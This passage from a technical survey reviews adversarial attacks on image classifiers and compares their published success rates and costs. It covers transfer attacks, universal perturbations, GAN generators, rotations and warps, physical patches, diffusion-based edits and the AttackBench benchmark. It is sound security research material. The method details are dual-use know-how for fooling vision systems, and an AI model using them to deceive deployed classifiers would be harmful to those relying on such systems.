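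The winning defence placed a denoiser, a network trained to remove the effect of adversarial noise, in front of each of four classifiers and averaged their logits. The team had trained its denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on ensembles, so they were well suited to countering attacks like the winning entry. This type of denoiser is one of the five defences in TransferAttack. MI-FGSM, using a single surrogate, fooled it on 17.9% of images, while the best recent attack fooled it on 98.1%.

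### Transforming the image at each step

Another way to avoid overfitting is to alter the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions or brightness. The benchmark combined the following four transformations with MI-FGSM, and the averages again exclude the surrogate.

- The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. It averaged 45.6%.
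- The Translation Invariant Method (TIM) aims for a perturbation that works on slightly shifted copies of the image. It approximates the average gradient of those copies by blurring a single gradient. It averaged 33.9%.
- The Scale Invariant Method (SIM) averages the gradients of copies whose pixel values it has multiplied by ½, ¼ and so on. It averaged 43.5%.
- Admix blends in a small portion of an image from another class before computing the gradient. It averaged 53.0%.

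DIM has the best tradeoff between success and computation of the four, because it still needs only one gradient per step. SIM and Admix need one for each copy of the image.

TIM's effect varies widely between targets, which its average does not show. TIM raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model, but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% against Swin, an undefended transformer.

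*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced DIM and tested it against three top defences from the NIPS competition and three official baselines. DIM with momentum had an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack. Without momentum, DIM did about as well as MI-FGSM, so input diversity and momentum seem to complement each other.

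### Attacking features inside the network

All the attacks above increase a loss computed from the network's final output. An attacker can instead disrupt the features in an intermediate layer, in the hope that different models detect similar features. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) averages the gradients with respect to each feature over many randomly masked copies of the image. It gives large weights to features that matter consistently across the copies, then suppresses them.

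FIA was only slightly better than MI-FGSM in the benchmark. The best feature-level attack, BFA, had an average success rate of about 71%, counting the surrogate itself, so how an attack selects its features matters a lot. BFA tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models are likely to share.

### Looking for a broad region of high loss

Suppose the surrogate's loss reaches 6 at one point but falls to 1 a short distance away, while it stays at 4 throughout another region. An ordinary attack favours the peak. If another model's loss surface is similar but shifted slightly, the image from the peak may have a loss of only 1 on that model, while an image from the flat region still has a loss of about 4. Papers call flat regions like this flat maxima, or flat minima if they write the attack as a minimisation. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing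 Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) cautions that the region must also have a high loss, and that it is hard to achieve both.

Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) looks for an image around which the lowest loss is as high as possible. It finds the nearby point with the lowest loss by running a small attack in reverse, with steps that reduce the loss. With 400 steps, the last 300 of which each include ten of these inner steps, RAP computes about 3,400 gradients. Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN) instead maximizes the loss minus a penalty for steep slopes near the image.

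Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, avoid RAP's inner attack by reusing old gradients. The benchmark lists a version of their attack as Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF). Each step works as follows:

1. Choose 20 random points within 2ε of the current image.
2. Move each point slightly in a direction that should make it worse for the attacker, estimated from the gradients of the two previous steps.
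3. Compute the gradient at each of these points for an objective that rewards a high average loss and penalises variation between the points.
4. Average the gradients, add them to the momentum and take an ordinary MI-FGSM step.

MEF averaged 75.7% on the 12 other targets, compared with 48.8% for VMI-FGSM. At 20 gradients per step, MEF takes 400 passes, slightly fewer than VMI-FGSM, so its advantage comes from how it uses the gradients.

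Flatness is not a complete solution. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that RAP can stop at a poor point if it searches too small a neighbourhood, while PGN can settle on a small flat patch with sharp slopes around it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how badly an attack can do on unseen targets. The bound depends on the attack's success on the surrogates, the sharpness of the loss and the difference between surrogates and targets. An attacker can reduce this difference by using more varied surrogates.

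### Using several surrogates

An ensemble attack usually averages the logits, probabilities or losses of several models and then takes an ordinary step. In the benchmark, attacking four convolutional networks together had an average success rate of 52.2% against the four transformers and five defences. MI-FGSM using only ResNet-50 averaged 27.7% against the same nine targets. Using four surrogates takes four times as many passes as using one.

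In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) increased variety without adding passes by using a different random four of 20 pretrained convolutional networks at each step. The table shows average success on eight targets, including two transformers and four defences, at ε = 16/255.

| Surrogates used at each step | Passes with MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | PGN |
|---|---|---|---|
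| the same 4 | 80 | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| a random 4 out of 20 | 80 | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| all 20 | 400 | 93.2% | 97.6% |

With MI-FGSM, changing the four models at each step gave about three quarters of the gain from using all 20, with a fifth of the computation. PGN gained less because it already succeeded on most images.

More complicated ways of combining models have a weaker record. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested four (SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER), and only AdaEA did better than plain averaging, by 0.3 percentage points. These results hardly support their conclusion that adaptive weighting and similar adjustments beat plain averaging. Yang and colleagues did measure a clear gain for SVRE, from 72.6% to 79.8%, but choosing four random models at each step gained more than twice as much.

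### What the highest scores cost

The top attack in the benchmark is Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS), by Guo and colleagues. At each step, it adds several random perturbations to the image and applies random chains of one to four transformations to each result. It then averages the gradients from these transformed images and the untransformed image, and takes an MI-FGSM step. With the default five perturbations and five chains per perturbation, it needs 26 gradients per step, or 520 passes in ten steps.

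The table compares the main attacks. The pass counts follow from the settings in each attack's own paper or in later comparisons. The last column gives the benchmark's published averages.

| Attack | Passes per image | Surrogate | Average of the 12 others | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 49.2% | 28.7% | 30.3% |
| I-FGSM | 20 | 99.6% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 20 | 99.9% | 33.1% | 38.3% |
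| DIM | 20 | 98.7% | 45.6% | 49.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 420 | 99.6% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| PGN | about 800 | 98.7% | 68.2% | 70.6% |
| MEF | 400 | 99.3% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 520 to 18,020 | 99.8% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

All except FGSM take ten steps, so comparing them by steps would hide most of the differences in computation. The range for OPS is wide because Guo and colleagues tested several settings, and the benchmark paper doesn't specify which one it used. In Guo and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18 surrogate, OPS fooled a vision transformer on 58.7% of images with 520 passes, 71.2% with 2,020 and 76.3% with 18,020. The earlier version of MEF reached 43.3% on the same transformer with about 400 passes, so OPS is probably the better choice at around that number of passes too. With very few passes, DIM did better than OPS.

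Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that many newer attacks don't beat older ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM both came after VMI-FGSM, but their average success rates, with the surrogate included, were 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. Several newer input transformations did worse than DEM, an early extension of DIM that averages gradients over several resized copies. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to papers that leave out relevant baselines or compare an input transformation only with gradient-based attacks. They recommend reporting how much computation an attack takes, and saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, since rounding can change the result.

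The exact scores may not hold for other models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also generated their attacks on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255, but used only images that every model in their comparison classified correctly. OPS fooled their ViT on 65.0% of images, compared with 90.6% for the benchmark's ViT. For MEF, the figures were 33.8% and 68.4%. Images that the benchmark's ViT misclassified without any attack explain little of the gap, because I-FGSM had a success rate of only 7.5% on that model. OPS was still the best of the seven attacks they tested, but MEF fell behind two others that it had beaten in the benchmark.

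### Aiming for a chosen class

Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that different models tend to use similar image regions to recognise the true class, but very different regions to recognise the target class. If an attack adds the features of a marmoset to one corner, it may fool the surrogate but have no effect on a model that uses a different region to recognise marmosets.

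The attack therefore tries to spread features of the target class across the whole image. It divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random and makes nine extra images, each showing one block on a plain background. It then pushes these nine images and the whole image towards the target class together. This increased the overlap between the attention areas of a VGG-16 surrogate and a ResNet-50 from 38% to 65% of the ResNet-50's area.

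Zeng and colleagues added this method to the Logit attack, which directly raises the logit of the target class. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 16/255, average success on four other models rose from 38.6% to 49.7%. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, it rose from 2.1% to 8.4%. Both attacks took 200 steps, but the combined attack processed ten images per step instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

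TransferAttack allows 300 steps for targeted attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues also ran L2T, an untargeted method that learns which input transformations to use, with a target class. In their table, L2T has an average success rate of 56.6%, including the surrogate, compared with 41.3% for Everywhere, although they single out Everywhere as the best of the input transformations. L2T did at least as well as Everywhere on every model and defence.

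Most targeted attacks succeeded between 0.0% and 0.3% of the time on the adversarially trained model. The benchmark reports a 45.2% success rate for OPS on this model, which is hard to believe because OPS did worse than L2T on all seven undefended targets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured an average of 11.7% for targeted OPS on three undefended models, but they allowed just ten steps.

### Robust models as surrogates and targets

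Adversarial training can make a model a much better surrogate. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests at ε = 16/255, plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended models on 6.2% of images on average. PGD on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled four undefended models on 78.5% on average. OPS on the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 71.9% and needed far more passes.

The surrogate's architecture also affects the success rate. Switching to an ordinary ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, raised OPS's success on the ViT from 65.0% to 92.8%.

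Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that success at 16/255 may reflect general damage to the image rather than a weakness the models share. Perturbation size can't fully explain the success, because PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50 used the same budget and rarely succeeded. Still, perturbations from a robust model may change the image's visible content more than those from an ordinary model. At ε = 4/255, the best of the seven attacks from the ordinary ResNet-50, again OPS, averaged only 14.3% success.

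Adversarially trained models are much harder to fool at this smaller budget. None of the seven attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on more than 2.2% of images. Among four adversarially trained models with different architectures, transfer success averaged 5.8% for PGD and 5.9% for OPS, so OPS's transformations made almost no difference. White-box PGD fooled the same four models on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, so a low transfer success rate is poor evidence that a model is robust.

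Purifiers, defences that clean the image before an ordinary classifier labels it, did much worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD through one diffusion-based purifier and tested the resulting images on eight others, including simple filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models. At ε = 4/255, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average. However, every purifier fed the same ResNet-50, whose gradients the attacker could use, so only the purifier was unknown to the attacker.

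## Universal perturbations, trained generators, rotations and patches

FGSM computes new noise for each image and keeps the change small at every pixel. An attacker can instead compute one perturbation for all images or train a network to produce perturbations. The attacker can also change many pixel values by a large amount, for example by rotating or warping the image or adding a sticker.

### One perturbation for every image

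Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single perturbation v that changes the labels of most images. Their method builds v from many small DeepFool perturbations:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the label changes, go on to the following image.
3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find a small extra perturbation that changes the label, and add it to v.
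4. Project v back into the budget.
5. Repeat for the whole set until v changes the labels of the desired share of images.

They used 10,000 training images and ε = 10/255, then tested v on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows how often v changed the label given by the network it was computed on and by five other networks.

| Network used to compute v | Labels changed on that network | On the five others |
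|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

These fooling rates count every changed label, even when v corrects the network's mistake on the original image, so they are not attack success rates.

A universal perturbation v computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. It mostly pushed images towards a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of image space. Training VGG-F further on images with such perturbations helped only a little, as a new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels.

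Once the attacker has the universal perturbation v, attacking a new image takes one addition and no passes through the network. This succeeds less often than running repeated gradient steps on each image separately.

### X-Transfer: a universal perturbation for CLIP

The CLIP model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. CLIP can therefore work as a zero-shot classifier, without any training on labelled examples of the classes. The user writes a short caption for each class, and CLIP predicts the class whose caption best matches the image.

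*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) computes a universal perturbation that makes an encoder's output for the altered image as different as possible from its output for the original, so it requires no labels. The attack draws on a pool of up to 64 encoders but uses only some of them at each step. The attack favours encoders that the perturbation fools least, but also tries ones it has rarely used.

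The test used eight datasets and nine encoders from outside the pool, with ε = 12/255. Huang and colleagues report the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 70% to 28% counts as a 60% loss.

| Perturbation | Loss on ImageNet | Average loss on eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| From a single encoder | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| C-PGC, the best earlier method | 40.4% | 51.6% |
| X-Transfer, 4 of 16 encoders per step | 56.0% | 69.2% |
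| X-Transfer, 8 of 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| X-Transfer, 16 of 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% |

Choosing encoders at random gave an average loss of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the selection rule that Huang and colleagues credit for the attack's results. Most of the gain over a single encoder therefore comes from having a varied pool, as with the randomly chosen surrogates in the previous section. Using all 16 encoders at every step took 8.0 GPU-days, four took 2.3, and one took 0.3, though the results with one were close to those with all 16.

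### Generators that output a perturbation in one pass

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, used this approach for an attack called AdvGAN. Its generator G takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Training minimises

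L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

L_adv falls as the target classifier's prediction moves towards the attacker's chosen class. L_GAN falls as the altered images become harder for the discriminator to recognise as altered. The last term penalises perturbations with an ℓ2 length above c, and α and β set the terms' relative weights. The attacker needs the target classifier's gradients only while training the generator.

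At ε = 8/255, AdvGAN succeeded on 99.3% of CIFAR-10 images against one undefended network. At ε = 0.3, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network to 88.93%, slightly below the 89.3% that PGD achieved with up to 4,000 passes per image. A trained generator needs one pass per image.

To check how visible the changes were, Xiao and colleagues showed people 100 ImageNet images next to their altered versions. People chose the altered image as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But these perturbations had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, less than three brightness levels, so most other attacks would probably have passed the test under the same limit.

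### When a generator pays for its training

A generator saves time only if the attacker uses it on enough images. The break-even number is

training time / (time per image with the other attack − time per image with the generator)

Xiao and colleagues measured the time to alter 1,000 images. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation-based attack took more than three hours. They don't report how long AdvGAN took to train. Suppose training took one hour and PGD with 100 steps takes 100 times as long as FGSM.

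| Other attack | Time for 1,000 images | Images needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.06 seconds | 60 to 72 million |
| PGD, 100 steps | 6 seconds (assumed) | about 600,000 |
| Optimisation-based attack | more than 3 hours | about 330 or fewer |

Under these assumptions, PGD would attack a test set of 10,000 images in one minute, so training a generator for that test would waste almost an hour. A generator makes more sense for an attacker who expects to alter millions of images, or who will lose access to the model after training.

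*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) states that its generator needs retraining when the target class or the model changes, although a few rounds may be enough if it is already trained. The generator in *AI-GAN* (2020) takes the target class as an input, so it doesn't have to be trained separately for each target. Xiao and colleagues suggest using AdvGAN to speed up adversarial training, but the classifier changes throughout that training, so the generator would have to be updated with it.

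Later generators aim mainly at transfer. One called LTP learns to make an image's features inside a network differ from those of the original image. In Wang and colleagues' TransferAttack benchmark, it averaged 75.1% success across all 13 models and defences, close to MEF's 77.5%. GE-AdvGAN, a successor to AdvGAN, averaged only 52.2%. It fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, the benchmark's usual surrogate, so its generator may have learned from a different network, which would make the comparison less exact. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) criticises the original AdvGAN for often changing images excessively to raise its success rate.

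### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of their size, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only an angle and two shifts, so a grid search is practical. The paper's grid had 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, for 775 combinations. The search needs no gradients, so it also works as a black-box attack.

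They compared it with random choices of angle and shift, and with a version of PGD that adjusts both. The table shows accuracy for networks without adversarial training.

| Attack | Passes per image, at most | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
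| PGD, 200 steps | 400 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid search | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Trying ten random combinations of angle and shifts beat 200 gradient steps on every dataset. Gradient search gets stuck because the loss has many low peaks and flat regions as the angle and shifts vary. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found grid search to be the strongest rotation-and-shift attack. A grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more than one of 775, so 775 seems to be enough.

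Engstrom and colleagues limited the visible change only by restricting the rotation angle and the shifts. A 30° rotation is easy to notice but rarely hides what the object is. Rotation can also push parts of the image out of the frame, which might cause some of the errors. To rule that out, they trained networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

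Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Under grid search, it lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST and raised it from 2.8% to only 6.0% on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts worked far better, with 69.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet.

### Smooth warps

A rotation moves all pixels according to one rule, whereas the stAdv attack, introduced by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gives each pixel its own displacement. The displacement determines the point in the original image from which the new pixel takes its colour. If that point lies between pixels, stAdv interpolates, so a point a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 0.4 to one with value 0.8 gets 0.5.

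Interpolation gives the attacker a gradient for each displacement, so L-BFGS can optimise them all together. It minimises

L_adv + τ·Σ ‖fₚ − f_q‖

where fₚ and f_q are the displacements of neighbouring pixels p and q, and L_adv is a logit loss like C&W's. The second term keeps the warp smooth by penalising neighbours that move differently. It does not limit how far they move together, so shifting the whole image would add nothing to it.

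On CIFAR-10, stAdv made two undefended networks predict a chosen wrong class 99.6% and 98.8% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of original and warped ImageNet-style photographs for two seconds each. In 2,740 answers, people picked the warped image as more realistic 47.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the warps were hard to notice but perhaps not invisible.

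Blurring the warped images with a 3×3 average restored the two networks' accuracy to only 45% to 50%. An attack designed to account for the blur succeeded almost every time, so blurring is not a reliable defence.

### Patches

An adversarial patch replaces only part of an image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a universal patch to work in any scene. At each training step, they put it on random images at random positions, sizes and angles, then changed it to increase the average log probability of a target class. Because training varies its placement, the patch can also work as a printed sticker.

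"Adversarial Patch" demonstrated the attack on VGG-16, which labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The paper also tested patches digitally, inserting them into 400 test images for each patch size. The patches worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size.

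Brown and colleagues limited the patch's area but didn't try to make it hard to see. In some tests they disguised it with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. An attacker may not need to hide a patch if nobody checks the images or if people take it for decoration.

A universal patch has to be much larger than a perturbation designed for one image. SparseFool needed to change a median of about 146 pixels or fewer in a 224×224 image, while a patch covering 10% of that image would change 5,018. Brown and colleagues found that their patch transferred to some extent to a commercial recognition app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

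### Editing an image through a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting with noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, edit the latent in an attack called DiffAttack:

1. Compress the image and run the last five of 20 denoising steps in reverse, which gives a slightly noisy latent.
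2. Remove the noise again, decode the image and run a surrogate classifier on it.
3. Change the noisy latent to increase the classifier's loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30 iterations.

Two further terms guide the changes. One spreads the diffusion model's attention away from the labelled object, to try to fool other classifiers too. The other keeps the model's self-attention maps, which reflect the image's layout, close to those of the original.

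DiffAttack sets no limit on how much a pixel may change. Chen and colleagues instead measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. The unaltered images scored 57.8. Reversing ten steps without the layout controls gave 97.9, reversing five gave 66.7, and the full method gave 62.3. Because FID compares whole sets, a low score doesn't guarantee that each altered image still resembles its original.

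With a ResNet-50 surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten other undefended models from about 89% to 39.2%, with an FID of 62.6. The best pixel-based attack in the same tests, S²I-FGSM, reduced it to 40.9%, with an FID of 79.8. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, two pixel-based attacks transferred better than DiffAttack. Newer pixel-based attacks also outperform it. In TransferAttack, DiffAttack averaged 48.2% success, far below MEF, so it is a poor choice if the only aim is a high success rate.

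*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes two other diffusion attacks. AdvDiff adds gradients towards a target class while the diffusion model generates an image, and Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to clean the image during a gradient attack.

These diffusion attacks take a lot of computation. DiffAttack's 30 iterations require at least 150 forward runs of a large denoising network, plus backward passes. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) measured 8.55 seconds per image for AdvDiff and 7.35 seconds for the similar AdvDiffuser, with a ResNet-50 and RTX 3090 graphics cards. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), a newer attack that edits latents using only queries was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as DiffAttack, but two pixel-based attacks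 were faster than both.

### Why these success rates have no common scale

Universal perturbations and those produced by trained generators can stay within a norm limit, so testers can compare these attacks with PGD at the same ε if they define success the same way for all of them. Rotations, warps, patches and diffusion edits have no equivalent ε.

Suppose an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns black pixels white and white pixels black. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible, yet the picture looks the same. An ℓ∞ limit that allowed the shift would also allow an attacker to replace the whole image.

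The success rates of rotation attacks and PGD can't be compared directly, because both depend on the limit chosen and no rotation angle corresponds to a given ε. Grid search with a 30° rotation limit left an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network with 6.0% accuracy, while 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 left a similar network with 45.8%. A 5° limit would have left accuracy higher under grid search, and a larger ε would have lowered it under PGD, so the gap doesn't show that rotation is the stronger attack.

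Tests with people could provide a common measure, but existing ones use different methods. In the AdvGAN and stAdv studies, people chose which of two images looked more realistic, while in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw single images and judged whether each was original or modified. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework for human evaluation and applies it to DiffAttack and two other diffusion attacks. Even a shared test would measure only whether people notice a change, which matters little for a patch that isn't meant to be hidden.

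A tester should therefore report each kind of change separately, with its limits. Combinations are also worth testing, because when Engstrom and colleagues combined an ℓ∞ perturbation with rotation and shifting, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the two separate losses.

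## Ranking attacks when all get the same budget

Papers that introduce an attack usually show it beating earlier ones, but readers can't combine their results into one ranking. One paper may report success at ε = 8/255 and another the median distance. If an attack succeeds on 60% of images at 8/255, its median distance could be anywhere below that, such as 7/255 or 2/255. The papers also use different models, code and amounts of computation. The code alone can change a result considerably, as the conflicting distances for DeepFool showed.

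Running many attacks on one platform doesn't solve these problems by itself. The 2019 platform DeepSec tested 16 attacks on 13 robust models, but Cinà and colleagues point out that it used a single arbitrary budget and had no measure for ranking attacks by effectiveness. Its implementation flaws also drew significant criticism, including a published critique by Carlini.

### How AttackBench runs the attacks

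AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, gives every attack the same models, images and maximum number of passes. It tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code.

The attacks run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images. There are five CIFAR-10 models:

- an undefended network
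- a network with a certified defence, which can prove some of its robustness
- a network that combines adversarial training with calibrated confidence
- a network with an unusual activation function that masks its gradients
- a network that combines adversarial training with data augmentation

The four ImageNet models are an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and saves the closest adversarial image found during the run. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack gains nothing by continuing.

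Comparing a fixed-budget attack with a minimum-norm attack requires a search for the smallest ε at which the fixed-budget attack succeeds. For ℓ∞, the search starts at one brightness level and doubles ε after each failure or halves it after each success until one value has failed and another has succeeded. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest failing value and the smallest successful one. If an attack needs at least 5.2 levels to fool the model on an image, the search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.125 and 5.1875, and ends with a successful perturbation of at most 5.25 levels. These ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200, enough for 100 gradient steps.

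The attacks otherwise keep their default settings, except for C&W, whose usual 10,000 steps for each constant would exceed the limit.

### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an attack by how close its perturbations come in size to the smallest successful ones that any tested implementation found for each image. These smallest distances give a curve of robust accuracy ρ(ε), which shows the lowest accuracy demonstrated at each perturbation budget ε. The curve for the attack being scored can never be lower.

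Let ε₀ be the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero, A the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* the area under the best known curve. The score is

(ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on clean images, so ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. An attack that always fails within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1. (The AAAI paper prints ρ(ε₀) in the formula, which would be zero, but its explanation refers to clean accuracy.)

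Suppose the best known distances for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack finds 1, 2, 4 and 6. The model classifies all four correctly without an attack, so ρ(0) = 1, and ε₀ = 4. The area under a curve equals the average distance, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The attack's area is therefore (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75, and the best known area is 2.5. The score is

(4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.83

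The formula corrects for clean accuracy. Adding an image that the model already misclassifies, whose distance is zero for every attack, lowers clean accuracy to 0.8 and changes the two areas to 2.2 and 2. The score, (3.2 − 2.2)/(3.2 − 2), is still 0.83.

However, one very robust image can change the score considerably. If the fourth image had a best known distance of 40 and the attack also found 40, the score would rise to 0.99, even though the attack would still exceed the best known distance on the third image by a third. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't represent the same excess distance on every model.

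Cinà and colleagues average each attack's scores over the models for each dataset and report them as percentages. The scores are relative to the attacks tested so far, so if a new attack finds smaller perturbations, the scores of the other attacks change even if nobody reruns those attacks.

### Results for each norm

The table shows leading attacks for each norm, with PGD and FGSM for comparison under ℓ∞. VFGA is an ℓ0 attack that stops early. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the misclassified image closest to the original. A dash means the attack was not among the five best on ImageNet.

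| Norm | Attack | CIFAR-10 score | Passes per image | Seconds | ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | 1,998 | 292.2 | 99.8 |
| | FMN | 85.3 | 2,000 | 278.8 | 87.5 |
| | VFGA | 80.2 | 406 | 106.2 | 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | 1,990 | 279.6 | 97.3 |
| | APGD-ℓ1 | 90.9 | 1,530 | 892.4 | 98.0 |
| | FMN | 90.4 | 2,000 | 276.0 | – |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | 1,996 | 278.0 | 98.6 |
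| | APGD | 92.9 | 1,530 | 709.2 | 95.9 |
| | APGD, targeted | 92.2 | 1,004 | 641.8 | 98.1 |
| | FMN | 90.8 | 1,996 | 275.3 | 97.1 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6 | 1,213 | 626.1 | 99.2 |
| | APGD | 97.5 | 1,530 | 711.5 | 97.0 |
| | PGD (AdvLib) | 93.2 | 1,990 | 281.8 | – |
| | PDPGD | 90.8 | 1,984 | 284.6 | 98.2 |
| | FGSM | 62.9 | 60 | 7.9 | – |

The passes and seconds are for CIFAR-10. The passes are averages over the five models, but each time is for whichever model took longest, probably on one batch of 128 images. If so, an attack listed at 280 seconds would take about six hours on the full test set.

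σ-zero has the clearest lead. The leading ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are within a few points of each other, and their order partly depends on the dataset. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best. This doesn't mean that each is good under every norm, as PDPGD scored only 39.3 under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10. Some of the benchmark's authors also helped to invent σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and two of them wrote AdvLib, one of the libraries. The common rules and public code make favouritism less likely, but independent tests would still be useful.

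APGD's extra time in the table comes mostly from how it is coded. The search soon needs a different ε for each image in a batch, and only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks allow this. AdvLib's APGD averaged 96.2 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and took at most 278.2 seconds, while the original code scored 97.5 and took up to 711.5. Most of this time difference should disappear in a test at one fixed ε. FGSM's 7.9 seconds is also specific to one library, TorchAttacks. Four other libraries' versions made almost the same number of passes but took about 30 seconds.

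An average over five models can hide a failure on one of them. Under ℓ∞, AdvLib's FAB scored between 96.6 and 98.4 on four of the CIFAR-10 models but 0.6 on the one with masked gradients. ALMA has a low ℓ2 average for a similar reason. It scored 37.6 on the model with masked gradients and 62.5 on the one with calibrated confidence, but 98.4 on the network that combines adversarial training with data augmentation, where DDN scored 96.6. So the benchmark doesn't contradict Scionis and colleagues, who gave ALMA much of their ℓ2 budget.

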